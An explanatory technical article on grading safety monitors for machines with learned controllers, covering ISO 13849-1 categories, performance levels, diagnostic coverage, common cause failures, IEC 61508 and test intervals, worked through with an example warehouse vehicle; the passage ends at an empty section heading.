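# Graded safety monitors for learned machine controllers

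## What does a safety monitor do, and what changes when the controller is learned?

A safety monitor is a part of a machine that watches the machine, or the controller that runs it, and forces a safe response when it detects danger. One example is a light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses the beam. Engineers have long used such devices and grade them under standards such as ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, and IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. For most of that time, the controller was a relay circuit or a program that someone had written. Some robots, vehicles and aircraft now use controllers trained on data, and it is unclear how much of the old practice applies to them.

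A safety monitor goes by many names. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a literature survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists "safety kernel", "safety bag" and "emergency layer" among them. The survey also describes simplicity as a key characteristic, because a monitor must be highly reliable.

The running example is a warehouse vehicle that carries pallets through aisles where people also walk. A neural network turns camera images into steering and speed commands. A separate laser scanner on the front measures the distance to whatever lies ahead and can command the brakes without going through the network.

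The vehicle is invented, but its parts are ordinary. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the safety standard for driverless trucks, including autonomous mobile robots, has separate clauses for braking, speed control and the detection of persons in the path. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) models a warehouse of this kind and treats collision with a person as one of the main risks, to be handled by an emergency stop and by slowing down. Older vehicles had contact bumpers and had to move very slowly so that a touch did no harm. Scanners that detect people at a distance allowed much higher speeds, according to *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* by SICK, which makes such scanners. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a panel tested a cleaning robot in an underground area in Ulm, and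 the robot stopped in front of a flight of stairs after its certified scanner detected the edge.

### Safety functions, demands and dangerous failures

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook on ISO 13849-1 from the German accident insurers' institute, defines a safety function as one that reduces the risk from a particular hazard to an acceptable level. In practice, a safety function is a protective action with a trigger, a required response and a time limit. The action must suit the hazard. For example, a light curtain can't stop flying debris, so that hazard needs a solid guard.

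For the warehouse vehicle the hazard is running into somebody. Ferreira and colleagues use a similar mobile robot to show how an engineer gets from a general objective (do not collide with a human) to a requirement that a device can carry out: compare the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle the laser senses. With speed v, a delay t before the brakes take hold and a deceleration a, the vehicle needs a distance of

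s = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² (figures chosen for illustration), that comes to 1.05 m. At 3 m/s it comes to 3.6 m. The monitor commands braking when the measured distance falls to s plus some margin. Whether the object is a person or a pallet makes no difference to the rule, and this is a large part of why the rule is easy to write down.

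Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026), a Norwegian university text, counts everything from the sensor through the logic to the final device as part of the safety function. The scanner, its logic and the brakes therefore form one safety function together. Each part adds its own failure rate, so the total depends on which parts the function is defined to include. Hauke and colleagues describe a guard door that stops five drives when it opens. If the function covers all five, the total includes all five failure rates and may be too high for the application, even though only two of the drives can hurt the person at the door. They recommend redefining the function to cover only those two.

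A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. For example, if a worker steps out from behind a rack and the network does not slow the vehicle, the scanner has to stop it. IEC 61508 separates functions that face a demand at most once a year from those that face demands more often or continuously. For the first group, engineers calculate the average probability that the function fails on demand; for the second, they calculate the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. With few exceptions, engineers use the hourly figure for machinery.

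Lundteigen notes that a protective function separate from the control system, which acts when that system fails, may fall under either heading, depending on how often it has to act. On the warehouse vehicle, the demand rate on the scanner depends on how the network drives. A network that slows early for people produces few demands, but a retrained version might produce many, even if the scanner and brakes are unchanged.

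The safe state is the condition the safety function puts the machine in to remove the hazard. For the vehicle, that means standing still with the brakes on. On many machines, cutting power to the motor is enough, but a raised load on a vertical axis drops when the power is cut, so it also needs a mechanical brake. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its monitor has to switch to a fallback controller instead.

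A failure, in the wording of IEC 61508-4 that Iddir (2015), in *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function*, reproduces, is the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function. It is dangerous if it can put the safety system into a dangerous state or make it impossible for the system to do its job, and otherwise it is safe. If the scanner's output sticks at "blocked", the vehicle stands in the aisle and somebody has to fetch a technician. That is a safe failure. If the output sticks at "clear", the vehicle drives normally for days or months, until a demand comes and nothing happens. Engineers add automatic checks to protective equipment largely because of this long silent interval. (The standards also separate the failure, which is an event, from the fault, which is the state it leaves behind, as Pilz, a maker of safety controls, notes in its own glossary.)

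### Where the danger comes from

The ILO Encyclopaedia describes random hardware failures as physical faults that arise from wear and tear at random points in time. For example, a relay contact can weld shut or a laser diode can fail. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can measure the failure rate over many units, estimate the probability of a failure, and add a second channel in case one fails.

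Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or use, so a low rate of random failure does not protect against them. Hauke and colleagues stress that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating methods or the documentation removes them. If an engineer sets the scanner's trigger distance from the braking distance of an empty vehicle, a fully loaded vehicle at top speed will overrun every time, and a second scanner with the same setting will not help. Even two channels of different design can share a weakness. In the handbook's example, two standard controllers in a two-channel structure fail together when an overvoltage hits their power supply.

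A learned component adds another source of danger because it can fail even when no part has broken and nobody has made an identifiable mistake. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that the output of such a component can be wrong even when its developers designed and implemented it completely and through a reliable process. This happens because training uses a finite set of examples.

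*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, breaks the resulting error into parts. The engineers want a function f. Training searches a family of candidate functions h_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.

- The family may contain no member equal to f. The distance from f to the closest member is the approximation error.
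- The training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs, so the best function obtainable from them differs from that closest member. This is the estimation error.
- The search may stop short of the best function obtainable from the examples, which gives the optimization error.

These problems add to ordinary ones such as rounding. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark, at the time of their survey, labeled close to 91% of test images correctly. It was therefore wrong on roughly one image in eleven, even though the test images were of the same kind as the training images. Unfamiliar inputs make errors more likely. The survey gives the examples of a pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures and then shown people in winter coats, and of a dog crossing the road in front of a network with no category for dogs.

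The boundary with systematic failure is not sharp. A network with fixed weights will normally repeat its wrong answer when given the same image, much as a faulty program would. If the developers forgot to collect pictures from the night shift, that is a development mistake they can correct. Errors that remain after sensible data collection and competent training are harder to classify. Morikawa and Matsubara note that the automotive standard on safety of the intended functionality treats them as performance limitations, whereas one of their own designs counts them like component failures. The classification matters because that design relies on three or more redundant networks, and its calculations are valid only if the networks fail independently.

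### Why nobody can check a learned controller line by line

A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written design. Delseny and colleagues contrast it with a classical program, whose instructions determine its behaviour. In supervised learning, the form they consider, developers collect pairs (x, u) of an input and a desired output and adjust θ until h_θ(x) is close to u across the collection. For the warehouse vehicle, x could be a camera image and u the steering and speed that a human driver chose at that moment. Training produces a long list of numbers, the values of θ, and ends before the vehicle enters service.

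Functional safety standards assume that engineers write requirements, derive a design from them, write code from the design, and then test at each level against the document one level up. A reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. Morikawa and Matsubara find problems at each stage of this process for learned models. The requirements are hard to state because the output depends on an open environment whose conditions nobody can list in full. The parameters θ do not correspond to individual requirements, so engineers struggle to find the root cause of a wrong output. They also cannot confine the effects of retraining to one part of the model, so they have to validate the whole system again after every retraining.

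Learned controllers are also harder to test. A tester of ordinary software divides the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and tries values near the borders between them. This works for speeds, but a tester can't write down such borders for camera images. In 2020, Morikawa and Matsubara also rated four techniques for explaining what a model does, and none fully covered any of the activities that the standards call for. The tools have advanced since then, but even a good explanation of one output can't replace a specification.

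Ferreira and colleagues advise against relying on the network's raw confidence score as an alarm, since a network can return a wrong answer with high confidence.

A separate monitor is therefore appealing because it can spare engineers from having to explain the network. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, IEC 61508 lets engineers treat the learned component as not safety-related if they establish sufficient independence between it and the monitor and remove the causes that could disable both. The monitor must then meet the integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed, and the safety case depends entirely on the monitor.

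This arrangement works only if people can inspect the monitor itself. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) relies mainly on a learned control barrier, a trained function that generates safe commands for the robot. An earlier system instead surrounded its robots with dynamic safety fields at three explicit danger levels (green, yellow and red). A learned barrier may well be more flexible, but it means that the safeguard lacks a specification, just as the learned controller does.

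### Two meanings of monitoring

Engineers use "monitoring" for two activities. One is checking whether equipment still works. For example, a test routine switches a brake relay off and reads back whether the contact opened, or two processors compare results. The correct answer is known in advance, and a deviation means that something has broken. The equipment that runs such checks on a safety function and reacts to any fault it finds is called a test channel.

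The other activity is checking whether the controller's present action is safe. The scanner does this when it compares the distance ahead with the stopping distance. The network can steer toward a person even when every component on the vehicle is working. A memory test on the network's computer will still pass, correctly, because the memory has no fault.

The warehouse vehicle needs both the scanner, which guards against the network's mistakes, and self-tests inside the scanner, which check that its laser and electronics work. But a scanner can pass all its self-tests and still miss a load that juts out above the plane of its beam. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* describes a park-cleaning trial in which visual detection failed on the leg of a charcoal grill, a miss that can happen even when the camera works.

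Each activity has its own measure. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that its automatic checks detect. If the self-tests detect nine in ten of the scanner channel's dangerous failures, its diagnostic coverage is 90%. Monitor coverage is the share of hazardous situations created by the controller that the monitor detects and averts. Neither number can be calculated from the other. Engineers can list the ways a relay fails, but they have no comparable list of the ways a neural network can endanger a pedestrian.

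Morikawa and Matsubara propose a monitor that checks the output of a learned component. They cite Category 2 of ISO 13849-1, which describes a structure with test equipment, as one of the relevant clauses. In both cases, one part watches another and forces a safe state. But testing equipment is easily confused with judging actions, and an argument is still needed to show that equipment tests can judge actions.

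Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often assume that it perceives its surroundings correctly. A monitor that took its list of obstacles from the network's own cameras and software would approve a path through a person whom the network had missed. The scanner on the warehouse vehicle avoids this problem by making its own measurement.

Three questions follow. How do engineers grade monitors, and what do the resulting categories and performance levels measure? Can checks that run at startup and at intervals become continuous oversight of a learned controller? How can an assessor certify a monitor when nobody can fully specify what it should do?

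The warehouse vehicle is an easy case for the last of these, because stopping for every object is tolerable in an aisle but not on a road. Ferreira and colleagues consider an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for another moving vehicle. A simple laser signal does not carry enough information to tell them apart, and stopping for everything would make the car close to useless. The monitor therefore needs a camera and a trained classifier, which means it has no complete specification either.

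## How are monitors graded by redundancy and self-checking?

An engineer who mounts a laser scanner on the warehouse vehicle has to show that the scanner, its logic and the brakes are dependable enough for the injury they have to prevent. ISO 13849-1 uses two grades for this. A category (B, 1, 2, 3 or 4) describes how the equipment is structured and what happens when parts fail. A performance level, from a to e with e the strictest, describes how often, on average, the safety function fails dangerously.

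Engineers derive a required performance level from the risk, estimating how severe the injury could be, how often people come near the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, notes that these estimates vary because the criteria are subjective.

EN 954-1, a European standard from 1996, introduced the categories without any probabilities, and the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1 added the performance levels. The British committee voted against that edition. According to the foreword by BSI, the British standards body, the committee thought the document might lead to complex programmable systems whose safety performance did not suit their purpose.

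### The five categories

A channel is a chain of sensor, logic and output that can carry out the safety function by itself. On the vehicle, one channel runs from the scanner through a logic unit to a relay that keeps the brakes released while it has power. The categories cover only one or two channels, and machines with more are extremely rare, according to Hauke and colleagues.

Category B is a single channel with no checks. Its parts must withstand the expected load, vibration, dust and electrical interference. One dangerous fault, such as the relay contact welding shut, is enough to disable the vehicle's monitor without anyone knowing, so the accumulation of faults hardly matters. A Category B design can reach performance level b at best.

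Category 1 has the same structure but uses well-tried components. A component counts as well-tried if it has a successful record in similar applications, or if its makers built and verified it using principles that show it is suitable for safety work. A single fault still disables the safety function, but such a fault is less likely, and the limit rises to PL c. Microprocessors and programmable controllers do not generally qualify as well-tried. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, notes that the exclusion of complex components used to be a comment and is now part of the standard. A logic unit built around a processor therefore cannot qualify for Category 1, however long it has run without trouble.

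Category 2 keeps the single channel and adds a test channel. The test equipment periodically checks the scanner, logic and relay, and has its own way of stopping the vehicle. A fault can still disable the safety function between tests, until the next test finds it. If the test equipment fails unnoticed and the relay then welds, the vehicle is no better protected than in Category B. The standard therefore sets rules for how often the tests run and how reliable the test equipment must be. Category 2 can reach PL d at most.

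Category 3 requires that no single fault disables the safety function. The usual design has two channels that monitor each other. If the relay in one channel welds shut, the relay in the other still cuts the power and the brakes close. The channels detect some faults by comparing signals, but not all. An undetected fault can remain in one channel for years, and if the other channel then fails too, anyone who steps into the aisle has no protection.

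Category 3 does not strictly require two channels. Hauke and colleagues mention, as alternatives, single components that cannot fail dangerously and closely monitored systems that react to a fault fast enough to avoid the danger. Running two copies of a program on one processor generally gives no protection when the processor fails, even though it looks like two channels.

Category 4 has nearly the same block diagram as Category 3, but much more thorough checking. The equipment must detect a single fault at or before the next demand. If it can't, an accumulation of undetected faults must not disable the safety function. In practice, engineers often need to consider only combinations of two faults. Both categories can reach PL e, but Category 4 requires long-lived components and checks that catch at least 99% of dangerous failures.

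A monitor's grade depends on which faults the engineer counts. Because the number of conceivable faults is unlimited, the standard lets engineers leave out those that are technically very improbable, which it calls fault exclusion. They must give written reasons where these are not obvious. ISO (2026) has drafted a revision of Part 2 of the standard that covers the conditions for such exclusions. Since 2023, a PL e rating may not be based on fault exclusions alone.

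### From component lifetimes to failures per hour

The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D) is the average time before a component, or a whole channel, fails in a way that disables its part of the safety function. Engineers state it in years and usually assume a constant failure rate, so that the dangerous failure rate is its reciprocal:

λ_D = 1 / MTTF_D

In a channel, every part has to work, so the rates add up:

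1 / MTTF_D = 1 / MTTF_D1 + 1 / MTTF_D2 + … + 1 / MTTF_Dn

Suppose the scanner, the logic unit and the relay each have a mean time to dangerous failure of 90 years (an invented figure). The mean time for the whole channel is then 30 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so the channel fails dangerously about 1 / (30 × 8,760) = 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour.

Thirty years is a mean, so a channel may fail dangerously even in a vehicle that is scrapped long before then. With a constant failure rate, the chance that a channel has failed dangerously after t years is 1 − e^(−t/30). After 20 years, the service life that the standard's simplified method assumes, the chance is 49%, so without checks or repairs about half the vehicles in a fleet would have no working monitor.

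The input data are also rough. Manufacturers now publish figures for many components, but general databases don't usually separate dangerous failures from safe ones. Engineers then assume that half of all failures are dangerous, so they double the mean time to failure to estimate the mean time to dangerous failure. Hauke and colleagues accept this, arguing that optimistic guesses about some components and pessimistic guesses about others tend to cancel out.

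The standard rates a channel's value as low from 3 to 10 years, medium from 10 to 30 and high from 30 to 100. A channel below 3 years is unsuitable even for PL a. The calculation caps values at 100 years, or at 2,500 years in Category 4. The cap prevents a designer from relying on one highly reliable component instead of redundancy and testing.

The failure frequency then falls into one of five bands, which line up with the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508:

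| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | SIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

SIL 4, for frequencies below 10⁻⁸ an hour, has no counterpart among the performance levels. The single channel on the vehicle, at 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, reaches PL b. It would need a mean time to dangerous failure of a little over 38 years to reach PL c without any checks. Even at the cap of 100 years, the frequency is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is still PL c, so a higher level requires checks or a second channel.

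### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage measures how good the checks are. Let λ_DD be the rate of dangerous failures that the checks detect and λ_DU the rate of those they miss. Then

DC = Σλ_DD / (Σλ_DD + Σλ_DU)

The thorough way to find diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the checks detect, is a failure mode and effects analysis. An engineer lists the ways each component can fail, sorts them into safe and dangerous, estimates how often each occurs, and marks those the checks would detect. Most designers instead look up their test in a table of typical measures, which assigns it a coverage of 0, 60, 90 or 99%. Coverage below 60% is classed as none, 60 to 90% as low, 90 to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

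Detecting a failure counts only if the equipment then brings the machine to a safe state in time. For example, if a test detects that the relay that normally stops the vehicle has welded shut, the equipment needs a second way to stop the vehicle.

For a whole channel or system, engineers average the coverage of the parts and give more weight to the parts that fail more often:

DC_avg = Σ(DC_i / MTTF_Di) / Σ(1 / MTTF_Di)

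If the checks catch 99% of the scanner's dangerous failures, 99% of the logic unit's and 60% of the relay's, and all three parts have the same failure rate, the average is 86%. That falls in the low band, so the simplified method uses the bottom of that band, 60%, in its calculation.

Such rounding errs on the safe side, but it can give improved equipment a worse grade. Hauke and colleagues describe a designer who replaces an unreliable component that has very good checks with a more reliable one. The well-checked component then carries less weight in the average coverage, which can drop into a lower band and worsen the grade.

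### What a second channel buys

A vehicle with a second, identical channel can still lose its safety function to a common cause failure, which is one event that disables several channels together. Both scanners are exposed to such events because they sit on the same bumper, in the same dust, and share a power supply. If the two channels always failed independently and every failure were detected immediately, the safety function would almost never fail.

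The usual way to include it is the beta factor, β, which gives common cause failures as a share of one channel's dangerous failure rate:

λ_CC = β · λ_D

The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 sets β at 2%. For the two channels on the vehicle, that gives 0.02 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ = 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Adding more channels exposed to the same causes can't bring the frequency below this value.

The channels can also fail separately, one after the other. Suppose the checks detect a share DC of dangerous failures in each channel and technicians repair those immediately. The other failures stay hidden until the second channel fails as well, and the repair comes only after that. With λ as the dangerous failure rate of one channel, a vehicle with two good channels loses one unnoticed at a rate of a = 2(1 − DC)λ. From then on it loses the whole safety function at a rate of λ. Averaged over a service life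 T, the probability that the vehicle is running on one channel without anyone knowing is

p = a/(a + λ) · [1 − (1 − e^(−(a + λ)T)) / ((a + λ)T)]

and the safety function fails about λp + βλ times an hour. For 30 years per channel, 20 years of service and a β of 2%, the results are:

| Diagnostic coverage | Separate failures, per hour | With common cause | Performance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
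| 0% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| 60% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| 90% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| 99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | e |

Without checks, adding a second channel only cuts the frequency from 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, because over 20 years one channel can easily fail unnoticed and the other can then fail too. Most of the improvement from redundancy comes from finding the first failure before the second happens. Redundancy without checks fits no category, since Category 3 requires coverage of at least 60%.

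With 99% coverage the design just reaches PL e, and common causes account for almost four fifths of the remaining dangerous failures. If β were 5% instead of 2%, common causes alone would produce 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, and the design would drop to PL d however good the checks were.

The 2% comes from a checklist of countermeasures in the standard, not from measurements of the vehicle. The checklist is worth 100 points in total, and a design must score at least 65. Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference is worth 25 points, different technologies or physical principles in the two channels 20, separation of the signal paths 15, protection against overload 15, and protection against harsh surroundings 10. Well-tried components, a failure analysis and training for the designers are worth 5 points each. A design with 65 points gets the same 2% as one with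 100. Hauke and colleagues concede that the effect of common causes in a particular system is hard to quantify, and that without a precise failure analysis engineers can at best estimate β. At the highest performance level, the hourly figure therefore depends mostly on a value set by convention.

### The route through IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has no categories. It limits the SIL that a design can claim through two other quantities, and a failure frequency in the right band is not enough without them. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults the hardware can have and still perform the safety function, which is zero for one channel and one for a pair of channels. The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

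SFF = (Σλ_S + Σλ_DD) / (Σλ_S + Σλ_D)

where λ_S is the rate of safe failures. Texas Instruments (2024), which makes chips for voltage monitoring, describes both standards as combining a measure of the checks with the hardware fault tolerance. For complex elements such as microprocessors, IEC 61508-2 lets a single channel claim at most SIL 1 if its safe failure fraction is at least 60%, SIL 2 from 90% and SIL 3 from 99%. Tolerance of one fault raises each limit by one level. SIL 4 always requires hardware that tolerates at least one fault, as Microchip, another chip maker, notes.

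The safe failure fraction gives a higher figure than diagnostic coverage because it also counts safe failures. Take a logic unit whose failures are half safe and half dangerous, with checks that find 60% of the dangerous ones. Its diagnostic coverage is 60%, but its safe failure fraction is 80%. A designer could raise the fraction further by adding parts that tend to fail safely, without making dangerous failures any rarer. ISO 13849-1 is stricter both on this point and on structure. Under it, a single tested channel can reach at most PL d, whereas a single channel under IEC 61508 can in principle reach SIL 3, the counterpart of PL e.

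A SIL also covers how people develop and assess the equipment. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, describes how the requirements become stricter at higher levels. At SIL 1, one person independent of the development work may assess the software. At SIL 4, the standard highly recommends a separate organisation. Field trials and tests based on judgement may be enough at SIL 1 and 2, while SIL 3 calls for objective acceptance criteria where they are available. The most rigorous arguments are formal proofs. According to Microchip, two sufficiently independent elements, each developed to the standard for one SIL, can together support the next SIL up. Designers may raise the SIL this way only once.

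### Diverse monitors

A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first, so Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, includes diverse monitor techniques. A diverse monitor is a separately specified program that checks the main program against a few simple safety rules. It may run on the same computer as the main program or on a separate one.

Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a guide from a training firm, illustrates the same-computer version with a chemical dosing pump. Every 10 milliseconds the controller calculates a flow and sends it to the monitor with a sequence number and a checksum. The monitor confirms that the message is new and intact. It then checks that the flow is at most 100 units, that it has risen by no more than 10 units per 10 milliseconds, and that a positive command goes with a positive measured flow. If everything passes,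 the monitor opens a gate for one cycle and the pump follows the command. Otherwise it switches the pump off. The monitor can stay small because it does not calculate the correct dose.

This works only if the two programs are independent. In the example, they are written from different specifications in different languages, built with different compilers, and run in separate memory with separate clocks. Only the monitor can write to the safety output, and a hardware timer stops the pump if the monitor stalls. Programs usually lose their independence through shared libraries and global variables.

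On the warehouse vehicle, a monitor on the same computer as the network could check that the network never commands a speed above 3 m/s or too sharp an acceleration. A crash of the whole computer, or a fault in its memory protection, could still affect both the monitor and the network. The scanner with its own logic unit is closer to a monitor on a separate computer, which Risknowlogy describes as the stronger form of physical independence.

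Risknowlogy offers the version in which the monitor runs on the same computer as the controller for SIL 2 to SIL 4. This can't be enough by itself at SIL 4, because that level requires hardware that tolerates a fault, and a single computer doesn't. At any level, the monitor has to check what matters for safety, and the 61508 Association tells assessors to look for evidence that a diverse monitor covers the minimum safety requirements. The vehicle's neural network would itself count as safety-related if it were not adequately independent of the monitor.

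### The revisions of 2023 and 2026

The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 kept the five categories but applies each one to a subsystem instead of the whole chain from sensor to brake. For example, the scanner may be a Category 3 subsystem, the logic unit may have a SIL from its manufacturer, and the brakes may be Category 1. If the subsystems' failure frequencies are known, the engineer adds them up. Subsystems with a SIL qualify only if their manufacturers used the route based on safe failure fraction and hardware fault tolerance.

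For Category 2, the earlier text required a check of the safety function, which some readers took to mean that a test had to find every fault. According to DGUV, the new text instead requires fault detection in the channel, with coverage of at least 60% in each of the channel's three parts. The conditions on test rate and test-channel reliability used to apply only to the simplified calculation, but now apply to Category 2 in general.

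Category 4 allows 1% of dangerous failures to go undetected, yet it also requires that an accumulation of undetected failures not disable the safety function. A new note resolves this logical gap by letting engineers disregard undetected failures that are conceivable but practically irrelevant, provided they document and verify the decision.

The 2023 edition also widens a method for components without reliability data, and this change has drawn sharper criticism. The method assigns a performance level from the structure, the checks and the precautions against common causes. For the logic part, the designer may assume 10 years per channel, or 30 in Category 1, and can reach at most PL c. *Safety of Machinery* (2023), an IEEE talk by the machine safety consultant Doug Nix, lists the method among the edition's technical flaws. Nix asks how a component can count as well-tried when nobody has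 reliability information on it. He also objects to new rules that let designers use standard programmable controllers. He says that, for the same circuit, these rules and the ordinary calculation can give failure frequencies that differ by more than a factor of ten and performance levels that differ by at least one step. Nix advises against using the edition. His slides don't show the calculation behind the factor of ten, but his objection about missing data is fair even without it.

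ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report numbered ISO/TR 13849-3, gives formulas for the calculation itself, based on Markov models. A Markov model lists the states a system can be in (both channels working, one failed unnoticed, both failed) and the constant rates at which it moves between them. The two-channel calculation above is a very small Markov model. The simplified method of ISO 13849-1 also rests on Markov models, but designers see only a table of results, calculated for the 20-year service life and the 2% common cause share.

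With the new formulas, designers can enter their own values for both. They can also use other test rates and any ratio between the reliability of a channel and that of its test channel, and they can treat two unequal channels as they are. The simplified method first replaces unequal channels with two equal ones, whose mean time to dangerous failure is

MTTF_D = ⅔ · [MTTF_D1 + MTTF_D2 − 1 / (1/MTTF_D1 + 1/MTTF_D2)]

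This gives 71 years for channels of 30 and 100 years, and 67 years for channels of 3 and 100, so even a channel at the bottom of the permitted range hardly lowers the average. ISO expects the results to stay close to the existing table where both methods apply, but a designer with good reason to doubt the 2% can now calculate with a different share.

The technical report explicitly assumes that failure rates stay constant, repairs are perfect, and people or events demand the safety function at least once a year. ISO leaves safe failures out of the calculation so that failures that merely tend to be harmless can't improve the result, as they can with the safe failure fraction. It also leaves out systematic failures, so the hourly frequency covers only random hardware failures.

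### A correct grade for the wrong function

A high grade does not prevent the mistake in the earlier example, where the trigger distance was set for an empty vehicle. If the loaded vehicle can brake at only 1.0 m/s², it needs 5.1 m to stop from 3 m/s and overruns a 3.6 m trigger distance by 1.5 m, even with a Category 4 scanner system at PL e. The failure frequency is still correctly calculated as below 10⁻⁷ an hour, because the equipment does exactly what the engineer specified.

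Risknowlogy's dosing pump example contains a similar but harmless mistake. As printed, the comparison with the measured flow would keep the pump from ever starting, because the flow is still zero when the first positive command arrives. Running the monitor on two computers would not catch this, because both would produce the same result.

The standards address specifications through documentation and review, not through the hourly figure. Under the 2023 edition, as DGUV describes it, designers must record each safety function's triggering event, required reaction, permitted response time, active operating modes, expected demand rate, priority over other functions and restart conditions. Someone must review this document before design begins, and the final validation covers the specification again. The quality of these steps depends on the people who carry them out, and poor work does not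 change any term in the formulas. For the scanner, a reviewer can check the specification by loading the vehicle, driving it at full speed and measuring where it stops.

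## What do startup and periodic checks detect?

A brake relay that has welded shut goes undetected until a check finds it or the vehicle has to stop for someone. Category 2, in which a test channel monitors a single working channel, relies on the check finding the fault first. How well this works depends on when the check runs, which parts it tests and how the equipment responds to a fault.

### When a check runs

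DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook on the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, calls for a test when the machine starts up and another before any hazardous situation begins. The second test may come at the start of a new cycle or movement, at the moment of a demand, or at regular intervals if the risk assessment shows they are needed. A newer German handbook from DGUV, on the 2023 edition, calls for a test before or at the demand, early enough to prevent the hazard. Its examples no longer list machine startup separately. This changes little for the warehouse vehicle, since startup comes just before the first movement.

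At startup the vehicle stands still in its charging dock, so the test channel can run thorough tests. It can open the brake relay and read back whether the contact moved, run the motor gently against the closed brakes to see whether they hold, and have the scanner measure a panel at a known distance. The vehicle may drive only if every test passes. The tests themselves must not create a danger, for example by slowing the scanner's response.

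Once the vehicle is moving, opening the relay would stop it. A transistor output is easier to test, because the test can switch it off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for the brakes to react. Memory and processor tests can run in the background.

Some tests also prevent faults. According to DGUV, hydraulic valves that stay in one position for a long time can collect fine dirt in the sealing gap and stick. The seals of pneumatic valves can swell. Switching the valves regularly, for example at intervals of less than eight hours, helps prevent these problems. A vehicle with hydraulic brakes would therefore benefit from a brake test every shift, even if the test never found a fault.

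When a test finds a fault, the test channel normally has to put the machine into a safe state and keep it there until someone has fixed the fault. On the vehicle, a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) in the supply line could apply the brakes if the main relay's contacts have welded together. Where a safe state is not feasible, a warning may be enough for functions that require at most PL c, but not for those that require PL d.

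### Why tests must outnumber demands

DGUV explains that the 2023 edition requires periodic tests to run at least 100 times as often as demands occur. Suppose people step in front of the vehicle once an hour on average and the test runs every 36 seconds. A fault can appear at any moment between two tests, so the next test comes 18 seconds later on average. The chance of a demand in that time is about 18/3,600, or 0.5%.

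More generally, let T be the time between tests and r the demand rate. If demands arrive at random, the probability that at least one arrives between the fault and the next test is

P = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT) ≈ rT/2

The approximation holds when tests are much more frequent than demands. For one demand an hour, the formula gives:

| Time between tests | Tests per demand | Demand comes before the test |
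| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 seconds | 100 | 0.5% |
| 144 seconds | 25 | 2.0% |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4.8% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 37% |
| 8 hours | 1/8 | 88% |

The last row describes a vehicle that tests itself only at the start of each shift. For seven out of eight faults that develop during the shift, a demand would occur before the next test. A startup check therefore mostly detects damage already present when the vehicle is switched on.

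The standard allows a ratio of 25 as an exception. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues, 2020), a guide to the insurers' calculation software, adds 10% to the failure frequency in that case. For its example channel, with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years and 90% diagnostic coverage, the frequency rises from 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour and stays within PL d. The formula above gives an increase of about 7% for the same channel, so the 10% allowance looks sufficient. Below a ratio of 25, according to DGUV, whether testing has any effect depends mainly on the chance timing of tests relative to demands.

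Testing much more than 100 times per demand gains almost nothing. Tests with 90% coverage miss 10% of dangerous failures, however often they run. Other failures go undetected because a demand arrives before the next test. Together, these make up 11.8% of dangerous failures at 25 tests per demand and 10.4% at 100. Getting below 10% requires tests that find more kinds of fault.

Retraining the network can change the demand rate and therefore this ratio. If the scanner steps in four times an hour instead of once, the 36-second test runs only 25 times per demand. At five demands an hour, the ratio falls to 20 and the test no longer meets the condition. Engineers would therefore have to measure the demand rate again after each retraining, or choose a test interval short enough to allow for a higher rate.

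### Testing at the moment of demand

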